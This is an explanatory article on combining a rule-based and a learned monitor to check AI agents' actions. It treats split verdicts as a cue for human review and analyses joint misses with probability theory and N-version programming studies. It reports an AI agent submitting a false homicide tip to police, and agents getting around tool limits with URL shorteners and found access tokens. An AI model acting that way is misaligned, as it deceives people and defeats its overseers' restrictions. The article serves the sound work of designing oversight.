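# Disagreement between a rule-based and a learned safety monitor as a signal to review an AI agent's action

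## Two kinds of monitor and the four outcomes of a double check

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can change something outside the conversation. An agent with access to a command line, for example, can delete files rather than only write about deleting them. The people who run an agent can put a separate checker, called a monitor, between the model and its tools. The monitor examines each action the agent proposes and either flags it, meaning that the action looks risky, or passes it.

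Monitors come in two broad types. A rule-based monitor applies conditions that a person wrote in advance, such as a list of forbidden commands. A learned monitor judges actions based on its training, and may be a small classifier or a second language model asked whether the action is safe. Operators run both in the hope that they make different mistakes. When one flags an action and the other passes it, the operator can use this split verdict as a cue to have a person review the action. Whether that is a good use of the reviewer's time depends on how many risky and how many harmless actions produce split verdicts, and on how many risky actions both monitors pass.

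### What a monitor examines, and when

An action here is one call to one tool, with a few fields filled in. It might be a shell command, a line of text that the operating system carries out. For example, `rm -rf build` deletes the folder "build" and its contents without asking for confirmation. An action might also be a payment, with a payee, an account number and an amount, or a form submission, which sends what the agent typed into a web page to the site's owner. A deleted folder may have a backup, but a payment or a submitted form is harder to take back.

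A monitor can examine an action before or after it happens. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes both. In the first case, a classifier checks in real time for attempts to probe or escape a testing environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. In the second, automated monitors searched the transcripts of finished evaluations for escapes and badly configured test environments.

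A check made after the action has more evidence, since the transcript includes what happened next, but it can only lead to repairs. If the monitors disagree before the action, the agent has to wait while a person decides. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a monograph on operating agents that write software, draws a related distinction between an advisory review and an effective gate. An advisory review can record a rejection without stopping the action, while a gate enforces the reviewer's decision at the point of execution. A split verdict that only opens a ticket is therefore advisory.

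### One payment through both monitors

Suppose a company's agent has the job of paying the month's invoices, and it proposes to send $4,800 to a supplier of packaging.

The rule-based monitor checks the payment against two independent records, the invoice and the company's vendor database. It tests four conditions: the payee is in the database, the account number matches the one on file, the amount equals the amount on the invoice, and the amount is under the $10,000 limit for automatic payments. The monitor passes the payment if all four are true and flags it if any is false, regardless of anything else about the payment. The same payment checked against the same records always gets the same verdict, and anyone can see which condition failed.

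The learned monitor, in this case a language model, receives text containing the company's instructions to the agent, the emails the agent has opened, the steps it has taken so far, the proposed payment, and a question about whether the payment is safe. It returns a score, say from 0 to 100, and a threshold that somebody chose turns the score into a flag or a pass. The verdict depends on what training made the model sensitive to rather than on written conditions, and rewording the question can change it. A lower threshold flags more payments, both risky and harmless.

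If the payment is in order, both monitors should pass it. Small changes to the story produce every other result:

- An email from an unfamiliar address claims that the supplier has changed banks, and the agent puts the new account number straight into the payment. The number does not match the database, so the rule-based monitor flags. The learned monitor has the email in its text, and the email looks like a well-known kind of fraud, so it flags too.
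- The supplier has added a late fee of $150, which the finance manager approved in writing. The payment is now $4,950 and the invoice is for $4,800. The rule-based monitor flags the mismatch, because it has no condition about messages from the finance manager. The learned monitor has the message in front of it and passes.
- The agent believes the email about the new bank and updates the vendor database first, then pays. Every field now matches, since the agent itself wrote the record that the rule-based monitor uses as a source. That monitor passes. The learned monitor has the whole sequence in its text and flags.
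- A thief broke into the vendor database a week ago and changed the account number. The record matches, the transcript contains nothing odd, and both monitors pass. The money goes to the thief.

In the last case, a joint miss, both monitors pass a risky action. Their verdicts are the same as when both pass a harmless payment, so comparing them does not reveal the miss.

A flag from the rule-based monitor alone usually suggests a rule that ignores context, as with the late fee, while a flag from the learned monitor alone usually suggests a danger that no rule describes. There are exceptions to both. The finance manager's message could be a forgery, which can mislead a monitor that judges by text but not a comparison of two account numbers. A learned monitor may also flag a good payment because the supplier has an odd name. The reviewer should therefore use the direction of the split only to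 decide where to start. If only the rule-based monitor flagged the action, the reviewer should check that the excuse is genuine. If only the learned monitor flagged it, the reviewer should work out what the harm would be, and perhaps whether it needs a new rule.

When the two monitors disagree about the payment, exactly one of them is wrong. If the payment is risky, the monitor that passed it made the mistake, and if it is harmless, the monitor that flagged it did. The reviewer's job is to find out which. Agreement doesn't guarantee that there is a mistake to find, because two monitors that agree are either both right or both wrong.

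### The Philadelphia tip

Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, took a real action that most rules would have classed as ordinary. On July 18, 2026, at 11:27 p.m., it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It also claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which cites Anthropic's report. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

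In an automated test, the model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", one of which belonged to the police. Anthropic had told it not to log in, open accounts, give personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", ABC News quoted the company as saying.

Those were instructions to the agent, not a monitor. An agent that misreads or ignores an instruction can still use the tool, and Jarmak observes of a database accident that a warning in the prompt removes none of an agent's actual capabilities. The list could be turned into a rule-based monitor, but that monitor would very likely have allowed the false homicide tip. The form involved no password, new account or price, and its personal fields were blank. The only item on the list that could apply to the tip was "destructive", which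 no simple comparison of fields can test for.

Other rules are not obviously better. A rule about government sites that checked for addresses ending in ".gov" would have let the tip through, because the site's address was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. A rule against all form submissions would have stopped the tip, but it would also have blocked many searches and newsletter sign-ups, which could be a large part of the work for an agent meant to try things out on random web pages.

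The tip's meaning shows that it is false, because a program that had witnessed nothing told the police that it remembered seeing someone. A learned monitor could detect that from the text, but it could also have passed the tip on the reasoning that Claude was only making up examples. Anthropic itself, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, said that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content". So the tip could plausibly have produced a split, with only the learned monitor flagging it, or just as plausibly a joint miss. ABC News, Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) did not identify the monitors, if any, that were checking the run. The case therefore illustrates a kind of action, but it is not evidence for or against either type of monitor.

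The incident shows how long a bad action can go unnoticed. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and alerted the police on October 7, according to the police department. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests, The Straits Times reported. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune. Officials did not explain why it had gone to spam. The spam label kept the tip from detectives but did not lead anyone to ask where it came from.

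Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) places such cases in a category for sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted, one of four categories of unintended action, and reports that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. Another category, more relevant to rules, includes Claude's use of URL shortening services, which replace a web address with a shorter one, to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. These requests satisfied the tool's written conditions but defeated their purpose. Bot Mutiny describes a similar case in which Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map. It used them to query the server behind the map directly, and requests with valid tokens look much like any others.

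Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that the model cannot finish the task as given and works around the restriction instead of stopping. This is a problem for a rule-based monitor working alone, because an agent that keeps trying until something goes through will tend to end up taking actions that the rules allow.

### Terms for counting mistakes

To compare monitors, or ways of using them, we have to count their mistakes. We call an action risky if a person who knew all the facts would have wanted to stop it, and harmless otherwise.

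A monitor's miss rate is the share of risky actions it passes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero and a false-alarm rate of 100%.

The base rate is the share of all actions that are risky, which may be very low for an agent doing office work. The yield is the share of reviewed actions that turn out to be risky. If a reviewer checks 40 split verdicts and finds two payments that needed stopping, the yield is 5%.

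The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that a monitor flags, but people often confuse it with the share of flags that are false. When nearly all actions are harmless, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% can easily raise more false flags than there are risky actions. Its yield would then be poor even though the monitor is a good one. The arithmetic for two monitors is slightly more complicated. A high yield can also mislead, because it describes only the actions that somebody reviewed, and there may still be many joint misses.

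### Three ways to combine two verdicts

The simplest policies for an operator with two monitors are to block an action if either monitor flags it, or to block it only if both do. A third policy is to block the action if both flag it and send it to a person for review if only one does.

| Verdicts | Block if either flags | Block only if both flag | Send splits to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
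| Only the rule-based monitor flags | Blocked | Runs | Person decides |
| Only the learned monitor flags | Blocked | Runs | Person decides |
| Both pass | Runs | Runs | Runs |

Blocking an action when either monitor flags it catches everything that at least one monitor catches, but it also produces the false alarms of both. The payment with the approved late fee would be blocked. Blocking only when both monitors flag an action removes most of those false alarms, but a risky action then has to get past only one monitor, and the payment that followed the tampered database record would go through. Only the third policy uses the disagreement as information, because the first treats a split the same as a double flag and the second treats it the same as a double pass.

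The third policy also costs more to run, because both monitors have to check every action. An operator might reasonably save money by running the learned monitor only on actions the rule-based one has passed, but would then miss the cases where the rule-based monitor flags an action that the learned one would pass. The operator also has to decide what happens to an action while it waits for review. If it goes ahead when nobody answers within the hour, the third policy turns into the second on a busy day, and if it lapses, the policy turns into the first.

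The reviewer can also be wrong. Jarmak points out that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence needed for a judgement, and that large software organisations were already short of review capacity before agents added to the workload. When the monitors disagree about the late fee, the reviewer needs to see the two amounts that failed to match and the finance manager's message side by side. With only a notice that the monitors disagree, the reviewer has to repeat the whole check.

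An action that both monitors pass goes ahead under all three policies (bottom row of the table), so the reviewer never sees any that both passed by mistake.

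## What probability theory says about split verdicts

The number of risky actions that reach the reviewer depends on how often each monitor misses one and how often both miss the same one. The number that go through without review depends only on how often both miss the same one, which gets less attention than the two separate miss rates.

### Counting the splits

Write m1 for the rule-based monitor's miss rate, m2 for the learned monitor's, and m12 for the joint-miss rate, the share of risky actions that both monitors pass. (The "12" is a label, not a number.) The rules pass a share m1 of the risky actions, and the joint misses lie inside that share, so the rules alone miss m1 − m12. In the same way the learned monitor alone misses m2 − m12. A risky action produces a split in exactly these two cases, so

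share of risky actions that split = m1 + m2 − 2·m12

Both monitors flag the remaining 1 − m1 − m2 + m12.

Harmless actions work the same way with false alarms. If f1 and f2 are the two false-alarm rates and f12 is the share of harmless actions that both monitors flag, then

share of harmless actions that split = f1 + f2 − 2·f12

The yield follows from Bayes' rule, which turns the frequency of some evidence among risky and among harmless actions into the chance that an action showing that evidence is risky. Call the two split shares S (risky) and H (harmless), and the base rate b. Then

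yield of reviewing splits = b·S / (b·S + (1 − b)·H)

The top line counts the risky splits and the bottom line counts all splits.

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 actions, 100 are risky. The rules miss 40% of the risky actions and falsely flag 2% of the harmless ones. The learned monitor misses 10% and falsely flags 5%. The example assumes for now that the monitors are conditionally independent, meaning that among risky actions, and among harmless ones, one monitor's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. Then 40% of 10%, or 4%, of risky actions are missed by both monitors (m12), and 2% of 5%, or 0.1%, of harmless actions are falsely flagged by both (f12).

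| Verdicts | Risky | Harmless | Share that is risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 54 | 100 | 35% |
| Only the rules flag | 6 | 1,898 | 0.3% |
| Only the learned monitor flags | 36 | 4,895 | 0.7% |
| Both pass | 4 | 93,007 | 0.004% |

About 6,835 actions get split verdicts, and 42 of them (0.6%) are risky. At two minutes per review, checking them all would take about 228 hours, or nearly five and a half hours for each risky action found. Both monitors flag about 154 actions, of which 54, or roughly one in three, are risky.

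Odds show why the gap is so wide. Before any verdict, the odds that an action is risky are 1 to 999. A flag from the rules is 30 times as common among risky actions as among harmless ones (60% against 2%), and a flag from the learned monitor is 18 times as common (90% against 5%). Under conditional independence these factors multiply, so a double flag raises the odds 540-fold, to slightly better than 1 to 2. In a split, one monitor's pass partly offsets the other's flag. The learned monitor passes risky actions about a tenth as often as harmless ones, so when only the rules flag, the odds rise about 3-fold instead of 30-fold. When only the learned monitor flags, they rise about 7-fold instead of 18-fold.

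In this example, a split is weaker evidence of danger than a flag from either monitor running alone. The rules alone would raise 2,058 flags with a yield of 2.9%, and the learned monitor alone would raise 5,085 with a yield of 1.8%. Disagreement here mostly means that one monitor has raised a false alarm and the other has not, although people tend to treat it as alarming in itself.

Splits are worth reviewing because blocking all of them would stop 6,793 harmless actions, and running all of them would let 42 risky ones through. But an operator with time for only a few hundred reviews should look at the double flags, the actions that both monitors flagged, before any split. An operator who blocks double flags and reviews only splits never sees the 100 harmless actions among the double flags. Adding the double flags to the review queue would lengthen it by about 2%.

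To see what the rules add, suppose the operator dropped them and sent every flag from the learned monitor to a person. That person would review 5,085 actions and find 90 risky ones. With the rules back in place, the system blocks the 154 actions that both monitors flag, which removes them from the review queue. The rules also add 1,904 actions that only they flag. Six of those are risky, or about one in every 317.

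All of these figures depend on the base rate. If 1% of actions were risky rather than 0.1%, the same monitors would give splits a yield of about 6%. The miss rates also depend on the setting. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of the mathematics of running several programs side by side, points out that a program's reliability is specific to a particular environment. A miss rate measured on a test set of crude attacks may not hold for an agent that pays invoices.

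### When the misses overlap

If the misses are not independent and the rules also miss everything the learned monitor misses, the joint-miss rate rises from 4% to 10%, while the separate miss rates stay at 40% and 10%. The monitors then split on 30 risky actions instead of 42, and 10 risky actions pass both monitors instead of 4.

If each monitor's miss rate stays fixed, every extra joint miss reduces the number of split verdicts by two. The only way to add a joint miss is to take one action that only the rules missed and one that only the learned monitor missed, and move both misses onto the same action. Both monitors then pass that action and flag the other, so the number of double flags also rises, from 54 to 60.

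An operator watching a dashboard would notice almost nothing, even though two and a half times as many risky actions would go through. Total splits would fall from 6,835 to 6,823, well within ordinary daily variation. The monitors would agree slightly more often, and a larger share of the actions they both flagged would be risky. The 1,898 actions flagged only by the rules would no longer include the six risky ones, so a reviewer who checked them all would find no risky actions.

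False alarms can overlap as well. If the learned monitor also flagged every harmless action that the rules flag, the harmless splits would drop from 6,793 to 2,997, which would help the reviewer. However, the harmless double flags would rise from 100 to 1,998. With only 54 risky actions flagged by both monitors, the share of double flags that are risky would fall from 35% to 2.6%. The 35% figure therefore depends heavily on the two monitors raising false alarms for unrelated reasons.

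With these four error rates, a double flag is a stronger sign of danger than a split however the monitors' errors overlap, although the exact yields depend on the overlap. At least 50 risky actions and at most 1,998 harmless ones get a double flag, so at least 2.4% of double-flagged actions are risky. At most 50 risky actions and at least 2,997 harmless ones get a split verdict, so at most 1.6% of those are risky. Other error rates could give a different ranking.

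An operator also cannot infer from the split rate how often both monitors miss the same harmful action. One monitor is wrong in every split, so the split rate is a lower bound on their combined error rate. It gives no upper bound, because two monitors that make the same errors never disagree.

### Why yes-or-no verdicts are a hard case

Engineers have compared the outputs of separately written programs for decades, and cases where both are wrong are usually easier to detect with programs than with monitors. If two programs both miscalculate an invoice total, they will often produce different wrong totals, and the mismatch reveals the error. If two monitors are both wrong about a risky payment, they both pass it, because a pass is the only wrong verdict, so comparing their verdicts doesn't reveal the error.

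*Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) points out that when voting programs have only two possible outputs, all incorrect responses must agree. Earlier models of voting had treated agreement as correctness. The paper separates the two and works out how the difference depends on r, the number of possible outputs. If all wrong outputs are equally likely, two programs that are both wrong give the same answer with probability 1/(r − 1). This probability is 1 in 1,000 for 1,001 possible outputs, but it rises to 1 when there are only two. Two monitors that both miss an action they should have flagged therefore never produce a split verdict.

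But a large number of possible outputs does not guarantee protection. McAllister and colleagues call it the best case when all wrong answers are equally likely. If one mistake is much more likely than others, such as forgetting to add tax, many programs will produce the same wrong total, and the effective number of outputs shrinks.

This suggests comparing more than the verdicts. An operator could have each monitor report the payment's destination account number, the amount, and the invoice it relied on. If the learned monitor passes a payment because an email confirmed one account number, while the rules pass it because the database holds another, the operator would have a disagreement to review even though the verdicts match. Comparing account numbers would not help if both monitors read the same false number.

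Two programs with binary outputs cannot both be wrong at once if they can only err in opposite directions. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes pairs of faults in reactor-protection programs that never caused both programs to fail together, because one fault could only produce a wrong "1" and the other could only produce a wrong "0". The equivalent for monitors would be a rule set so strict that it errs only by flagging, paired with a learned monitor that errs only by passing. This pair would have no joint misses, but the rule set would flag a great many harmless actions, and the reviewer would have to check each of those that the learned monitor passed.

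### Why monitors built separately can still fail together

Two monitors built by people who never spoke to each other will generally not fail independently. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) illustrates why with an emergency cooling system that has two similar pumps and works if either one starts. If one pump has failed, that is a reason to suspect stressful conditions, which make the other pump more likely to fail as well. The failures are linked because the pumps face the same conditions, even though neither pump affects the other.

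For programs, the counterpart of a stressful environment is a difficult input. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a whole population of programmers who could have written a program to a given specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of their programs that would fail on it. This is the input's difficulty. Now pick two programs at random, which is about as independent as two developments can be. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall rate of joint failure, average this over all inputs. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so

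joint failure = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The mean difficulty is the failure rate of a single program, so its square is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is the correction to that figure, and it is never negative. It is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They illustrate this with two coins, each of which lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

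That excess is small because the difficulty barely varies. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with more variation. A program faces five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99% of the traffic and never causes a failure. The other four are rare, and their difficulties run from 0.1 to 0.7. A single program fails on 0.58% of occasions. If two programs failed independently, they would fail together on about 0.003% of occasions, but the true figure is 0.37%, over a hundred times higher. Adding the second program still cuts failures by about a third.

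The excess cannot be that large for monitors as weak as the pair above. Joint misses cannexceed the better monitor's misses, 10 in 100, so dependence can multiply the independent figure of 4 by at most 2.5. If both monitors missed only 1% of risky actions, dependence could multiply the joint misses by as much as 100. Assuming independence can therefore understate joint misses by a larger factor when the monitors are better.

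A pair of learned monitors fits the Eckhardt and Lee model most closely, because similar training is likely to make the same actions hard for both. Suppose each monitor misses 2.5% of 80 easy risky actions and 40% of 20 hard ones, or 10% overall. If their misses were independent across all 100 actions, both monitors would miss the same action once on average. If their misses are independent only within each group, the average is 3.25 joint misses, almost all of them in the hard group.

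Difficulty can come from the structure of a check as well as from its subject. Bishop explains that when a program combines several conditions with "or", an error in one condition stays invisible unless all the others are false. Unrelated errors in two programs then tend to surface on the same inputs. A rule-based monitor has this structure because any one failed condition triggers a flag. It flags a payment with an unknown payee, a wrong account number and an odd amount even if its account check is broken. The broken check matters only when nothing else is wrong with the payment, and such a payment probably also gives the learned monitor fewer signs of a problem.

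Experiments broadly fit the theory. In a well-known test by Knight and Leveson, separately written programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) looked for a similar effect in pairs of present-day checks on agent actions, scoring a case as difficult if monitors outside the pair got it wrong. For pairs of language-model judges, it estimates that shared difficulty accounts for 54% of the excess joint failures in one setting and 62% in another, but warns that the data cannot reliably determine the share.

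### The case for pairing unlike monitors

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped the assumption that both programs come from the same population. Teams that work by different methods may find different inputs difficult. Each method, A and B, then has its own difficulty for each input, and the formula becomes

joint failure = (mean difficulty for A) × (mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

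The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and zero if there is no such tendency. It is negative if A's hard inputs tend to be easy for B, in which case the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee's result is the special case in which each input is equally hard for A and B, so the covariance is a variance.

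The best theoretical argument for pairing rules with a learned monitor is that cases that are hard for one may be easy for the other. Rules are good at exact comparisons but bad at interpreting meaning, while a trained model interprets meaning fairly well but may overlook two transposed digits in an account number.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that 50 of the 100 risky actions, such as a payment to the wrong account, break a written condition, and the other 50, such as the false police tip, are harmful because of their meaning. The rules miss 5% of the first group and 75% of the second, for an average of 40%. The learned monitor misses 18% of the first group and 2% of the second, for an average of 10%. If the monitors are independent within each group, they both miss 1.2 actions on average. If the learned monitor's two rates are swapped, so that it too does worse on the second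 group, its average is still 10%, but the joint misses rise to 6.8.

| How the misses overlap, per 100 risky actions | Split | Both flag | Both pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No joint misses at all | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Each monitor is strong where the other is weak | 47.6 | 51.2 | 1.2 |
| Conditional independence | 42 | 54 | 4 |
| Both are weak on meaning | 36.4 | 56.8 | 6.8 |
| The rules miss everything the learned monitor misses | 30 | 60 | 10 |

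Each monitor's miss rate is the same in every row, so an operator cannot tell which row applies from a test that reports only those two rates. The false homicide tip, which both kinds of monitor could have let through, shows that the pessimistic rows are plausible.

Littlewood and Miller proved only that better-than-independent behaviour is possible. Twelve years later, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming it in a real application, and suggested that it might be little more than a mathematical curiosity. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, also conclude that nobody can tell in advance whether efforts at diversity have achieved even independence, and that it is prudent to expect worse than independence. There isn't much reason to be more optimistic about monitors. The idea that rules handle fields while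 models handle meaning is plausible, but it remains untested until somebody counts the monitors' misses.

Difference is not the only thing that matters, either. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a second method can be very unlike the first and still make a worse partner, because it is too unreliable in its own right. The figures above include an instance. Two similar learned monitors, each missing 10% and sharing a hard group, jointly missed 3.25 actions in 100. The rules and the learned monitor jointly miss 4 if they are independent. So a second learned monitor would catch more than the rules would, unless the rules are strong in the right places, in which case the figure drops to 1.2. (This leaves out false alarms and the cost of running a second model.)

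These models also average over all the programs that a method might produce, whereas an operator has one particular rule set and one particular learned model. Littlewood and colleagues derive the same formula for a specific pair of programs. Each program either fails on a given input or doesn't, so its "difficulty" is 1 or 0, and the covariance is between the two programs' failures. For two monitors, m12 therefore equals m1·m2 plus the covariance of their misses. A particular pair may be much better or worse than the average for its type. Eckhardt and Lee note that two programs drawn from their model could happen to fail on entirely separate inputs. The operator has to estimate m12 for the pair in use, which requires someone to examine actions that both monitors passed.

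### Can a rule set be the perfect partner?

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to avoid the covariance. One of them had worked on assessing the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. Either of the system's two channels can shut the reactor down. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults. The secondary channel is hard-wired and simple enough that an engineer might reasonably claim it has no design faults.

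Let pA be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand (an occasion when the system should act). Let pB be the probability that the simple channel, B, is not perfect, where "perfect" means that it will never fail, however long it runs. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does, so the probability of system failure is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.

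These two events are independent once pA and pB are known. Whether B has a fault is a fixed fact about B, the same on every demand, so it tells you nothing about whether A will fail on this particular one. Hence

probability of system failure ≤ pA × pB

Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary channels would be a mistake, because a difficult demand makes both more likely to fail. Here the two numbers can be multiplied, because the second isn't a failure rate and doesn't depend on how difficult the demand is. Littlewood and Rushby suggest plausible values of 1 in 1,000 for pA and 1 in 100 for pB, which multiply to 1 in 100,000. They add an allowance of another 1 in 100,000 for causes common to both channels, such as a mistake in the shared requirements, and arrive at about 2 failures in 100,000 demands.

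A short list of written rules looks like a good candidate for channel B because it is simple and deterministic, and an engineer can test it exhaustively or prove properties of it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends a similar design, and its example puts simple guards around a sensor that uses machine learning. The paper calls it reasonable to keep machine learning out of the guards because the guards need a higher degree of assurance.

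But the rules in the example miss 40 of the 100 risky actions. A single known failure rules out perfection, so pB is 1, and the bound on joint misses is the learned monitor's own miss rate of 10%. This bound adds no information, because any action both monitors miss is already one the learned monitor misses. No realistic rule set could be perfect at catching risky actions in general.

The claim could still hold for a narrower job. A rule that compares account numbers might be perfect at stopping payments to any account other than the one on file. Suppose the rules cover a share k of the risky actions and catch nothing outside it. Let a be the learned monitor's miss rate on the covered dangers and u its miss rate on the rest. Applying the Littlewood and Rushby bound to the covered part only gives

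m12 ≤ k·a·pB + (1 − k)·u

With k at 60%, pB at 1%, and the learned monitor missing 10% everywhere, the covered dangers contribute at most 0.06 joint misses per 100 risky actions and the uncovered ones contribute 4. Further work to prove the existing rules correct would therefore barely reduce joint misses, while extending the rules to cover 80% of dangers would halve them. If all of the learned monitor's misses fell among the uncovered dangers, u would be 25% and there would be 10 joint misses per 100 risky actions, even if the rules caught every danger they covered.

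Even in the cases a rule is designed to cover, it checks a stand-in for the danger. In May 1997, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as a sign of a faulty data bus. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby do not count this as a failure of the monitor, because it did exactly what its requirements called for. They conclude that "a perfect monitor is only as good as the properties that it monitors". How well a property matches the real danger varies from case to case, so it needs a reliability estimate and cannot be part of the claim that the monitor is perfect. The same mismatch can let a harmful action through, as when the payment rule worked perfectly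 but the money still went to the thief who had altered the vendor database.

The allowance for common causes needs just as much care. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a shared input stream, which could defeat a sensor and its guard together. If the rules and the learned monitor both read the supplier's account number from the vendor database, one false entry can make both give the wrong verdict.

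A fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 shows another kind of shared cause and involved something close to a split verdict. Two engines stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A faulty control computer was issuing correct commands that never reached the pumps. A simpler device measured fuel levels independently and could warn when they fell too low, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the system was probably designed this way to avoid false alarms, because the control computers had more sensor data. An operator creates the same arrangement by letting a confident learned monitor automatically overrule the rules to spare the reviewer false alarms.

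Sending split verdicts to a person lowers the standard a monitor must meet. Littlewood and Rushby show that a monitor needs an extremely strong claim to perfection if its false alarms trigger something drastic, but only a modest one if they just prompt someone to take a look. A false flag that takes two minutes to review is closer to a cockpit warning light than to the pilots' displays going blank.

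In practice nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and doubts about them may be linked. For example, an assessor who sees the learned monitor fail a test might start to doubt that the people who wrote the rules understood the dangers. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, handle this with a rule that Littlewood and Rushby sum up as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an operator is 95% sure that the learned monitor misses less than 15% of covered dangers, and 90% sure that the chance of a fault in the rules is below 2%. The operator can then be 85% sure that the chance that both monitors miss a covered danger is below 0.3%. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, extend the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect". Neither refinement addresses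 dangers that no rule covers.

Those dangers may also become more common once the rules are in place. The bound assumes a fixed mix of risky actions. This is reasonable for a reactor, because shutting it down once does not make it overheat in a different way. But an agent that works around restrictions responds to a block by trying another route, and its retries shift the mix towards actions that no rule describes. As the covered share k approaches zero, the joint-miss rate approaches u, the learned monitor's miss rate on actions that the rules cannot catch.

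## Experiments with independently written programs

Only measurement can show how much two monitors' misses overlap, and the oldest measurements of this kind come from ordinary programs. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on the same inputs, and software called a voter compares their outputs and uses the majority's answer. The hope is that the teams make different mistakes, so that when one version is wrong, the others outvote it.

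With only two versions there is no majority, so a mismatch can show only that something is wrong. This arrangement is the closest to a pair of monitors. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two systems that used it, each with a safe response to a mismatch. The slat and flap control of the Airbus A310 ran two programs on different microprocessors and disconnected itself if their outputs stayed too far apart. On the Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

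Some engineers also wanted to test programs by running two versions on a huge number of cases and accepting the output as correct whenever the versions agreed. This would save them from working out the right answers by hand. Two earlier experiments had used this method, so they could easily have missed errors that both versions shared.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence directly. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote the same program in Pascal. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile by checking fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combining the results. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to address ambiguities exposed by an earlier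 experiment. They told the students not to discuss the work and answered questions only by email.

Each student got fifteen worked examples for debugging. To enter the experiment, a program then had to pass 200 random cases. Each program got a different set of 200, because a common entry test might have filtered out the faults that several programs shared. The experimenters ran the 27 accepted programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million cases. Each input represented an unusual radar event, so Knight and Leveson estimated that one million inputs corresponded to about twenty years of use.

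Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. The test statistic in the paper implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs, and *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, calculates 127. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected one. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once. In the preliminary analysis, every fault shared by several programs involved programs from both universities, so similar teaching at one university doesn't explain the shared failures.

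For one pair of programs, comparing outputs could have missed almost all of one program's failures. Version 25, from Irvine, failed on 97 inputs, and version 3, from Virginia, also failed on 94 of them. If the failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been about 0.2 inputs. Only three of version 25's failures were therefore certain to produce a mismatch with version 3. The comparison would have worked well for detecting version 3's failures, because version 25 was right on 2,203 of the 2,297 inputs where version 3 failed.

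Failures overlapped much less in the average pair. According to the published counts, two versions picked at random both failed on about 13 inputs in a million. That is more than thirty times what independence predicts, but a single version failed on about 700 inputs, so a random partner shared only about 2% of its failures. The 2% somewhat understates the overlap among the other versions, because version 22 alone produced half of all the failures and was the only one to fail on most of those inputs. Even so, a departure from independence that invalidates a claim of extreme reliability may only slightly reduce the share of errors that comparison catches, depending on the pair.

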